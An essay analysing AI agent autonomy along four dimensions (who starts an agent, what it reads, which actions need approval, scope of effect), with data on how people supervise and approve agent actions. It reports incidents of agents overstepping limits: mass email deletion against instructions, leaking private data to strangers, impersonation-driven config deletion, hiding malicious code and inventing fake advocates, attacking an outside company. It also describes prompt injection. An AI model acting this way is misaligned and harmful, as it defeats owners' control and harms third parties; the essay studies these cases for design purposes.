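# Separating who starts an AI agent from who approves its actions

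## What an AI agent does, and four things "autonomy" can mean

An AI agent is a language model that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can only take in and produce text on its own. Tools let it do things like search a mailbox, edit files, run commands on a computer or pay an invoice. Most agent work so far is programming. Stein (2026) catalogued about 177,000 publicly available agent tools in *How are AI agents used?* and found that 67% served software development and related computing work.

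An agent's autonomy is how freely it works. The word covers four things that a designer can set separately: what starts the agent, what it may read, which actions it takes without anyone's approval, and how much it can change. People who build or regulate agents still often describe autonomy as a single level.

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" in conflicting ways since the 1970s, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), which compares two current company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which the language model directs its own processes and tool use. An agent can meet either definition whether it waits for a request or starts by itself.

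### The agent loop

Nearly all of these systems work in the same way, as a loop:

1. A trigger starts the agent. This is an event such as a typed request, a clock time, an incoming message or a call from another agent.
2. The model reads its instructions, the list of tools it may use and whatever came with the trigger, and picks a step.
3. If the step needs a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of text that names the tool and what to do with it. The software around the model, called the harness, executes the call.
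4. The harness adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
5. The model picks another step, and the cycle repeats until something stops it.

A run is one stretch of this work, from the event that starts it until it stops.

Anthropic's developer guide illustrates the loop with a small job. A programmer asks the company's coding agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first asks to run the tests, and three fail. It then reads the file and its test file. On the third turn it edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth it reports the fix and calls no tool, which ends the run. The model chose which files to open and what to change after a one-line request from the programmer.

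A run can also end because of an error or because it reaches a cap on turns or spending. A cap of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit. Anthropic's kit sets neither cap by default, so an agent given an open-ended request ("improve this codebase") can run for a long time.

People can control the loop at two points, and most of what follows depends on keeping them separate. One is step 1, the trigger. In a chatbot, the trigger is always a person's message, and for years nearly everyone encountered AI this way. *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) describes AI as sitting in a chat window until someone asked for something, but adds that this is "no longer always true". Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains how events can start office agents instead. When a new file appears in a shared folder, for example, or ten minutes pass, the trigger sends the agent a message describing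 the event, sometimes with instructions. The agent then starts working much as if a user had written to it.

OpenClaw, an open-source kit for personal agents, has a similar feature called a heartbeat. By default, it prompts the model every thirty minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. People still started most of the agents' actions, partly because the timers were buggy and often failed to fire.

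The other place is step 3, between the tool call and its execution. The model only proposes the call, and the harness can execute it at once, block it, or hold it until a person decides. In Anthropic's kit, the model receives a rejection message when a call is blocked, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

### Capability, agency and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can do. It is easy to mistake for autonomy because the two have tended to rise together. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by comparing an agent to an employee who can do a task alone but still has to ask first. Its framework, written for use inside ExxonMobil, rates each agent once for what it can do and once for what the company allows. The company can set the second rating anywhere up to the level of the first, so a strong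 agent may have to ask at every step while a weaker one does a narrow task unsupervised.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and their five-level scale is based on the user's role. Anthropic's kit supports their main point. With the same model, one setting controls whether the agent stops for approval before using tools that no rule covers or goes ahead with every tool it has.

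Agency is related to autonomy but harder to define. Feng and colleagues define it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice is determined by the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback is the reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adopts this distinction and specifies that agency includes what a system can perceive as well as what it can affect, since a lack of information limits an agent just as a lack of tools does. Mollick instead defines agency as "the initiative to act", which is close to what other writers mean by autonomy. Here, agency has the meaning Feng and colleagues give it.

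Setting capability and agency aside still leaves "autonomy" with two meanings, and they correspond to the two places in the loop.

In the first sense, an autonomous agent is one that starts without being asked. Microsoft writes that event triggers let an agent "act autonomously", and its beginners' course *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio* teaches people to add a trigger that fires when a new email arrives. In academic work, *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) also classifies an agent's autonomy by whether the initiative comes from the agent or from outside it.

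In the second sense, an autonomous agent does not stop for approval. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines low autonomy as pausing for approval at frequent checkpoints, and Anthropic's guide describes an agent with pre-approved tools as one that "runs autonomously". Neither usage depends on what started the agent.

In practice, writers use "autonomous" in more than one of these senses. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) describes agents that respond to a stream of events without waiting for a human message. Microsoft's course calls such agents autonomous, but Chase says they are not "necessarily completely autonomous", because a person may still review what they do. Shapira and colleagues use the word both ways in one paper, applying it to heartbeats and scheduled jobs and also to agents that send email and run commands by themselves.

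### The four dimensions

Earlier work has also divided autonomy into dimensions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats it as a "multidimensional and continuous property" and credits this view to Bradshaw and colleagues (2013), who looked at factors such as self-sufficiency and the setting in which a system works. The four dimensions below differ from theirs, and an agent's owner or developer can look up or change each one.

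1. *Initiation* is the starting of a run, or of a new goal within it, and the question of who or what controls that start.
2. *Information gathering* is what an agent reads, searches or observes, and whether it chooses this itself.
3. *Action autonomy* is the extent to which an agent takes steps that change something without approval of each step. Approval means a decision by someone or something other than the agent that lets a proposed action go ahead and could have refused it.
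4. *Scope of effect* is the largest change that an agent's permissions let it make. It counts how far the change reaches, whether anyone can reverse it, how long it lasts and how many copies of the agent are at work.

An agent's settings on all four, stated separately, are its autonomy profile.

Safin and Balta use "agency" to cover both information gathering and scope of effect, but there is a case for separating the two. They describe an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It reads widely and works without waiting for anyone, but it cannot change any official record. Stein makes the same distinction by sorting tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. Based on downloads, the last group's estimated share of tool use grew from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February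 2026, so a description of agents that was fair when most of them only looked things up quickly became outdated.

A single agent can also have different settings for different actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a user who lets the agent read a calendar at any time but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out. Even a rating like "action autonomy: high" therefore summarizes several settings for individual actions.

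### One email agent, two set-ups

An AI agent could handle the mailbox of someone who runs a small office. It could search and read the mail, draft replies, send them and delete messages. Its owner could set it up in two ways.

In set-up A, the agent does nothing until its owner asks. She types "deal with this week's supplier mail", and it reads, answers and deletes messages as it sees fit, without checking with her. Then it stops until her next request.

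In set-up B, every incoming message starts a run. The agent reads the message, looks up earlier correspondence if it needs to, and drafts a reply. It doesn't send or delete anything until she agrees.

| Dimension | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The owner's request | Every incoming message |
| Information gathering | Whole mailbox, as the agent chooses | Whole mailbox, as the agent chooses |
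| Action autonomy | Sends and deletes without approval | Every send or deletion needs the owner's approval |
| Scope of effect | Sending from, and deleting in, one mailbox | The same |

Neither A nor B is far-fetched. In February 2026, an agent did the kind of damage A could do when it raced through deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a safety research director at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting (Fortune, 2026). B is close to the email assistant that Chase built, which drafts outgoing mail for him to approve, edit or send back with comments. It is also close to OpenAI's Dots, a mass-market product whose agents look for useful work in the background with read-only tools. OpenAI opened Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription on December 2, 2026 (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an early tester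 whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it "after his approval".

Whether set-up A or B is more autonomous depends on what "autonomous" means. Capability and agency don't distinguish them, because both use the same model and tools. B is more autonomous in the sense Microsoft's course uses, since A never starts by itself. But in the sense Anthropic's guide uses, A is more autonomous, because B needs permission to send even a one-line thank-you.

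Counting user involvement, the basis of the definition from Feng and colleagues, does not settle whether A or B is more autonomous. Suppose forty messages arrive each working day and each needs a reply. In A the owner makes one request and the agent sends forty emails, while in B she makes forty decisions. A is more autonomous by this measure because it requires far less of her involvement. If she goes on holiday for two weeks, however, the agent in A does nothing. In B it completes four hundred runs without her, reading four hundred messages, running up a computing bill and leaving four hundred drafts in a queue. Measured by the work done without her, B is more autonomous, though neither set-up sends any email while she is away. Later sections use A and B as hard cases for definitions and rules.

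A more sophisticated count would not help. If we score each set-up 1 or 0 for starting without its owner, and 1 or 0 for acting without approval, A gets $(0, 1)$ and B gets $(1, 0)$. If a single autonomy score is a weighted sum of the two, with weight $w_s$ on starting and $w_a$ on acting, A scores higher than B exactly when $w_a > w_s$. Other formulas have the same problem, because each set-up beats the other on one count. Someone has to choose the weights, and the choice depends on what the score is for. An accountant tracking the computing bill will care mostly about starts, while a supplier who has received a rude email with wrong information will care whether anyone approved it.

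## Who or what starts the agent

In set-up B, any supplier who writes to the mailbox owner starts her agent, usually without knowing that she has one. The supplier does not seem to be in charge of when the agent works, because the owner chose this arrangement and can cancel it.

The puzzle goes away if we split a start into two parts, an event and a rule. A run begins when an event happens and a rule in force connects events of that kind to the agent. The supplier could have prevented a given run by not writing, and the owner could have prevented it by switching the rule off. Describing how a run started therefore means saying what the event was, who could have withheld it, who could have removed the rule, and which of these people know that the run took place.

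### Five kinds of trigger

A person's request is the most familiar trigger. Isa Fulford, who worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that "right now every agent task is initiated by the user". Someone who makes a request to their own agent controls both the event and the rule, and knows about the run. That changes once other people can message the agent. OpenAI blocks one way of doing this for Dots, its always-on personal agents. Only a dot's own user can text it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

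When an agent runs on a schedule, the only way to prevent a run is to remove the rule, because nobody can stop the set time from arriving. ChatGPT users can set a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly and can review all their recurring tasks in one place, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Scheduled runs count against the user's monthly message limit, so someone who has forgotten a task might first notice it when they reach the limit.

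When an outside event starts an agent, one person may have written the instructions and another may trigger the work. For example, ChatGPT can follow a channel in Slack, a workplace chat program. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the user describes what activity to follow and what to do about it, and new messages are then sent to the conversation so that ChatGPT can continue the work. A colleague who posts in the channel may trigger work without knowing it, and the user may not know either until a result appears. Users can also share event-triggered tasks, and each recipient schedules an independent copy that uses the recipient's own accounts. Presumably the person who wrote the task can't stop those copies by deleting the original.

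When one agent calls another, text written by a model starts the second agent. A person could have prevented the run by not connecting the two agents, or by stopping the first one. Often nobody will know the run happened without reading the logs.

An agent's own decision can also trigger a run, but the agent must make that decision during an earlier run, because a language model does nothing between runs. For example, it can create a scheduled job. The agent then has written the rule, and a clock or a message supplies the event. Its owner can prevent this by denying it access to the scheduler. Otherwise, she may not know that a new job exists unless she checks the list of jobs.

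The OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues studied in February 2026 had this ability but seldom created scheduled jobs unless their owners told them to. They tended to ask for detailed instructions instead, even when an owner had told one of them to act autonomously. They created jobs much more readily when carrying out someone's request. One agent, asked to keep up a conversation with another agent, scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. These were early 2026 models in a buggy harness, so later agents may not show the same reluctance.

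### Starting a run and starting a goal

Agents can take on a purpose that nobody gave them, even in a run that a person started. Shapira and colleagues saw this when a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange went on for about an hour before the agents shut down the scheduled jobs running it. By then they had designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and saved it as a reusable skill. The researcher's opening question was about coordination, but nobody had asked the agents to build anything.

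Finding a new way to reach a goal is different from adopting a new goal. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes a man in Australia who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The man had not asked for that and may not have imagined it, but it served the goal he had given the assistant.

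One way to tell a new goal from a means is to check whether the step would still have a point if the user already had what they asked for. Removing the stranger would have had no point then, so it was a means, and whether the agent should have needed permission is a matter of action autonomy. The coordination protocol would still have had a point after the agents had exchanged their messages, so it was a new goal and belongs under initiation. The test is less reliable when an agent works through a long chain of intermediate aims, because each can serve the one before it while the last has almost nothing to do with the request.

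In most of the alarming incidents of 2026, agents found new ways to pursue goals that people had set. Axios concluded that across dozens of breaches "humans defined the objective while the agents improvised the means". In one test that Mollick recounts, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute started a run of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with a hacking challenge and access to the internet. The agent hid malicious code in a bug fix and submitted it to an unrelated software project. Because a person had to accept the change, the agent invented other people to argue for it.

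In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's test agents attacked an outside company during runs that OpenAI's staff had started, while working on problems the staff had set. Mollick treats the incident as the main evidence that people no longer always decide what work an AI does. It is good evidence that agents choose surprising intermediate goals, but weak evidence that they start work without being asked.

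If Axios is right, restricting who may start an agent would have stopped few of these breaches, because someone wanted nearly every run to happen. But many of the breaches happened in tests, where staff start the runs and assign the tasks. A collection of such cases would contain few self-started runs even if agents in ordinary use tended to start themselves.

### Old instructions, timers and subagents

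Suppose the owner in set-up B wrote her rule in January, and a message from a new supplier starts a run in July. She didn't start that run in the ordinary sense. Under the definition here, the supplier's message is the trigger, but she still controls the start because she can remove the rule. That control is of little use if she has forgotten the rule exists. If an employee wrote the rule and then left, and nobody else can see it, the only way to prevent more runs is to cut off the mail.

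Old instructions, and even fairly recent ones, also go wrong in ways that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when it should stop. The researchers took several days to get the instruction right. They first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail.

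A periodic wake-up is harder to classify because the clock starts each run but the owner controls the schedule. OpenClaw's heartbeat runs the agent every half hour, or 48 times a day. If the agent finds nothing to do, it replies with a fixed code that OpenClaw hides, so the owner sees no sign of the run. Otherwise, it may answer an email, run a script or message the owner.

Who sets the goal depends on the checklist that the agent reads at each heartbeat. If the checklist item is to answer new supplier mail, the owner has set the goal. If the item is to deal with anything that needs attention, the agent chooses the goal, and the owner has delegated that choice along with the work. OpenClaw agents can also edit the checklist. In one of the experiments, someone other than the owner got Ash to write a timestamp into it. The timestamp was harmless, but a person who can get text into that file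 could add a task for every later heartbeat.

Subagents are agents that another agent starts to handle part of a job. Suppose the agent in set-up A receives its one request, "deal with this week's supplier mail", and hands each of forty messages to a subagent. That makes 41 runs, since each subagent has its own start and end. An accurate record needs both the immediate trigger of each run and the earliest trigger outside the agents. A log of immediate triggers alone would show forty runs started by an agent and one by the owner, making it hard to see that her one request led to them all. Recording only her request would hide the agent's choice of how many subagents to start and what to tell them. The record should also show whether stopping the first agent stops the rest, which depends on the harness.

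### Agents that obeyed strangers

The definition also has to cover cases where a stranger's message starts someone else's agent, which is the main subject of *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira and colleagues. They ran six agents, four on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command, and an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. Other people could reach the agents by email and on a chat server, and the researchers who took part were encouraged to break things.

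The agents did most of what non-owners asked unless the request looked harmful. They listed and transferred files, ran commands and disclosed email without their owners' involvement. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost message, said time was short and asked for a table of recent mail. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash handed over nine that were unrelated to him.

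The agents refused some requests, though not very consistently. When a non-owner asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug refused but revealed the owner's private email address. Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, then disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email.

The strangers in these cases both started runs and set the goals for them, which set-up B keeps separate. A supplier who writes to the mailbox in set-up B starts a run, but the owner's rule has already set the goal, which is to draft a reply. The supplier can change that goal only if the agent mistakes something in the message for an instruction, which is prompt injection. The researchers rarely needed prompt injection. They asked openly, and the agents treated nearly anyone who could reach them as entitled to give them work.

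An agent can't prevent future starts by deciding not to respond. After one researcher shamed Ash into promising to leave the chat server, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but then responded to the next person who addressed it. A rule still started Ash whenever a new message arrived, and Ash had no way to turn that rule off.

Owners could have prevented these runs by closing the channel, but only if they knew about the problem. Two agents agreed to remember all their conversations with one non-owner and kept a growing file for her without telling their owner. She then sent emails with attachments of about ten megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth.

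Restricting an agent to its owner's requests helps only if the agent can identify its owner. When a researcher changed his display name to match the owner's, the agent Ash detected that the account was different and refused him. The same trick worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt. There, the researcher got Ash to delete its memory and configuration files and reassign administrative access.

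Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures are possible and did not estimate how often they occur. They also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent through a chat server. A well-configured personal agent would be exposed to fewer strangers, but any agent that answers incoming mail is exposed to some.

### Consumer agents that begin unasked

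Soon after launching ChatGPT agent in 2025, OpenAI described agents' reliance on user requests as a limitation. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, OpenAI's applications chief, Simo, wrote that "most agents still need to be told what to do" and that the real breakthrough would be assistants that help without waiting for a prompt. Dots followed in September 2026.

Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that, between conversations, a dot reviews its user's connected apps and runs scheduled checks. Outside events can also start a dot. Reynar quotes OpenAI as saying that dots in its own offices "immediately start investigating" when a software bug appears in Slack. The term "always-on" can therefore cover several kinds of trigger in one product.

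OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an everyday example of an agent starting a task unasked. A dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and checks whether the store matches prices. Nobody asked it to look at television prices that day, so the dot started the task as well as doing the research. It waits for the user's approval before starting a refund request, which is the first step that affects anyone else.

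Users choose what a dot may do by itself and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. In large organizations, administrators also have some control over starts. Since November 18, 2026, dots have been available by default in eligible company workspaces unless an administrator opts out.

Proton's *What is proactive AI* (2026) says that Meta's rival agent, Muse, also "acts without a prompt". Proton sells privacy software, so it has an interest in making such agents sound intrusive.

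Coding agents may be heading the same way. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* relays a Wired report of code for a round-the-clock "Persistent mode" in the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The code suggests that OpenAI is trying out the feature, but the company may never release it.

### When people want unrequested help

Unrequested help can fail simply because it comes too late. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, about an earlier feature that researched topics for users without being asked, warned that people might get tips for projects they had already finished. A request is some evidence that the person still wants the help, but an agent started by a schedule or an old goal has to find that out in some other way.

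When choosing whether to act, ask or wait, the agent also has to judge whether this is a good moment to interrupt. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* suggests that people could signal their availability to agents, to reduce the mental effort of dealing with them. This proposal isn't based on observing users. The paper reviewed 90 visual data analysis systems and found that their agents had low autonomy, so these systems provide little evidence about agents that interrupt.

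Even a well-timed request may be unwelcome if people object to who is asking. Many OpenAI employees connect their ChatGPT to Slack, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, writes that people "really don't like" it when one of these agents asks them for help, even when they would happily do the same work for the coworker whose agent it is (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one executive's impression of one unusual workplace. The user may be content with an agent that starts by itself, while the colleague Brockman describes never agreed to the arrangement and has no rule to switch off.

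## Who lets the agent act

Once an agent is running, people can still control it by approving or refusing the actions it proposes. Telling the agent to ask first is not enough to give them that control. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent started deleting Summer Yue's email even though she had told it to ask before acting.

### An instruction to wait

Yue's agent had worked on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then ran it on her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", as SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts. The real inbox was much larger. The text of the run became too long for the model to read at once, so OpenClaw compressed it and lost Yue's instruction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

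Fortune quotes Yue as saying that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public log of AI incidents. When Yue later asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". That reply is weak evidence against the lost-instruction explanation, because her question had just put the instruction back into the model's context.

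Whatever went wrong inside the model, nothing outside it enforced Yue's instruction. The harness would execute a deletion whether or not the model had asked her first. If the harness had held every deletion until she agreed, the emails would have been safe even if the model had lost her instruction entirely. She thought her agent had the action autonomy of set-up B, which sends and deletes nothing without the owner's approval, but it had that of set-up A.

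### The parts of an approval

An approval has to come from someone or something other than the agent. To describe one, we need to know who decides, what the decision covers, when it happens, what the approver knows, and what happens if the approver refuses.

The approver is usually the user, but it could be an administrator or another program, as long as it has authority over what the action affects. An agent operating a phone can press "Allow" on a permission pop-up just as the phone's owner can. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tests how agents handle such pop-ups. The expected response in its tests is to deny or defer when a permission is only a convenience or has nothing to do with the task. The user never delegated the choice to grant such permissions, so an agent that grants one is approving its own action.

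An approval can cover one command, one file edit, a whole plan or a class of future actions. Most approval requests in current products show a single raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), but some agents ask the user to approve a plan instead. Approving plans fits how programmers already divide the work with agents. In about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Each instruction from a user led to about ten actions on average. However, a reasonable plan can still cause harm in its details. If the owner approves "Delete old newsletters", the agent may mistake an invoice for a newsletter and delete it.

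Standing approval covers a whole class of actions in advance, so its limits matter. An ordinary "Always Allow" button may let an agent use a tool without restriction. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tests a system that offers narrower grants, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. People may also choose to leave most decisions for later. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 35 people write rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each rule they could choose "allow", "never" or "ask", which leaves the decision until the agent wants to act. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

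Timing is harder to classify when silence counts as consent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched a playback of an agent's work. Letting the playback continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. Yan similarly suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel.

Suppose the owner in set-up B switches to a ten-minute veto, so that each reply goes out unless she objects within that time. While she is at her desk reading every draft, this works much like approval. During her two-week holiday, however, four hundred emails go out unread, whereas the original set-up would have held them in a queue. A veto period therefore counts as approval only when someone is reading the drafts and has time to object.

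A person can approve an action only while they can still refuse it, so agreeing after the agent has acted doesn't count as approving that action. It can count as approving the next one. For example, a programmer who reads code after an agent has edited it can still refuse to release it.

The approver also needs information that may not be in the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so an approver has a reason to refuse only if they know how the agent made the file.

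Finally, the harness must block any action that is refused and make sure that an approved action is the one that runs. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer reported approving an action and then finding that the agent had done something different from what they expected. A blocked agent may also look for another way to get the same result. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say whether they are rejecting a single action or the whole approach.

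### Watching, interrupting and checking afterwards

People also supervise agents without approving anything. With these methods, the agent can act even if the person does nothing, whereas an action that needs approval has to wait for the person's response.

| Method | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Allows or refuses a proposed action | The action doesn't happen |
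| Monitoring | Watches the agent work | The action happens |
| Interruption | Stops or redirects a run | The run continues |
| After-the-fact review | Checks the result | The result stands |

Monitoring an agent is only useful if the person can also interrupt it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes two ways interruption can fail. The user may get control back too late, as when someone asked OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen. Or the agent may carry on after the user tries to stop it, as Yue's agent did.

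Most programmers combine several methods of supervising agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 74% said they review an agent's changes by hand. Someone who approves few actions may therefore still supervise an agent closely in ways that a count of approvals would not measure.

### How people supervise Claude Code

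Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how supervision changes with experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. The data came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and from a sample of about a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could analyse the calls in that sample only one at a time, without reconstructing the runs they belonged to. To protect privacy, the company had its model Claude classify the records instead of having people read them.

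Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval, a standing approval for everything the agent may do, in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn here lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

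Anthropic interprets the numbers as showing that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble, and it concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action. The numbers fit this interpretation but don't establish it, because they don't show whether people interrupted the same sessions they had set to automatic approval. Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

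Experience may not be the cause of the increase in automatic approval either. The approval data covered only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more inclined to use automatic approval from the start. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the increase could come from people discovering the setting. People may also have less to correct as agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

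In the customer data, people were less involved in harder work. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Involvement also covers more than approval, so people may have approved fewer than 67% of the calls on complex tasks.

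Agents also stop on their own to ask the user questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. These questions are useful, but unless the harness enforces them, they have the same weakness as Yue's instruction, because an agent that fails to ask can continue anyway.

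All of this evidence comes from one company's models, and the most detailed findings come from a single product for programmers. Programmers can often test an agent's work before anyone depends on it. A person supervising an agent that sends email has less opportunity to do that, so the shift away from approval may be slower or less wise there.

### What a 93% acceptance rate means

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They may have stopped reading the prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue, or most of what the agent proposes may be fine.

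The acceptance rate doesn't show whether a user is reviewing requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are for actions that the user would reject if she understood them. A perfectly careful user refuses those 70 and accepts the rest, for an acceptance rate of 93%. A user who refuses 70 requests at random has the same rate, but she catches only about five of the bad ones and lets the other 65 through.

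More generally, if a share $b$ of requests are bad, and the user accepts a share $g$ of the good ones and $h$ of the bad ones, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} = (1-b)g + bh.$$

Anthropic's figure gives us the left-hand side but none of the three quantities on the right. For safety, we mostly want to know $b$ and $h$.

There is decent evidence that users don't pay close attention to permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of the respondents who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In the much smaller study in *Options, Not Clicks*, only 3 of 16 people said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents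 and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do.

But attentive people would also accept most requests if most were harmless. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw an ordinary approval prompt accepted 92% of the harmless requests, so a 93% acceptance rate is not suspicious in itself.

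The two explanations can also both be true, with one leading to the other. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an interviewee says, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more broadly that long use of reliable automation weakens the attention and skill approvers need. They have to judge each step as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan and earlier actions. If so, approvers could accept a larger share of bad requests as agents improve, even while the number of bad requests falls.

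The most direct way to separate the explanations would be to slip some bad requests into people's ordinary work and count how many they accept, which would estimate $h$. People would consent in advance, and the harness would block the actions. Independent reviewers with access to the full record could also judge a random sample of accepted and refused requests. That would estimate $b$ and show whether the refused requests tend to be the bad ones. Response times would be easier to collect but harder to interpret, since a quick yes may come from someone who has seen the same safe command a hundred times. Equally quick answers to dangerous or unfamiliar requests would be more informative.

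### How well people catch bad actions

Laboratory experiments give some idea of $h$, though under artificial conditions. Hossain and colleagues showed 80 unpaid volunteers twelve requests each, half of which broke limits set by the user in the scenario. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the bad requests. The rate fell to 43% for people who also saw the exact details of the action, and to 33% for those who also saw the user's original limits and a full log of the agent's steps. It was 24% when the same facts were organized around the action's consequences.

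More information seems to have helped, but it is uncertain whether the final reorganization did, because the estimated difference between the last two groups was compatible with no effect. With more information, decisions also took longer. The median was 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the most organized display. At those speeds, the owner in set-up B, who makes forty decisions a day, would spend about 22 minutes a day on approvals instead of 11. People may also do worse in real use, where far fewer than half of requests are bad and nobody has told them to expect a test.

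Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these extra actions. When a model handled some of the routine actions and passed the rest to the user, people approved 46%. People who had written their own rules approved 67% of the extra actions that their "ask" rules sent back to them. All three groups reported feeling strongly in control.

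Some of these approvals probably weren't mistakes. At least 84% of people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. An extra step is no longer overreach once the user knowingly agrees to it. It is harder to explain why 35% of those who decided on every action let the agent read private messages that it didn't need. People may have been more relaxed because no real messages or money were involved. The high rate among the rule-writers is also hard to interpret, because their own rules determined which actions they had to decide on.

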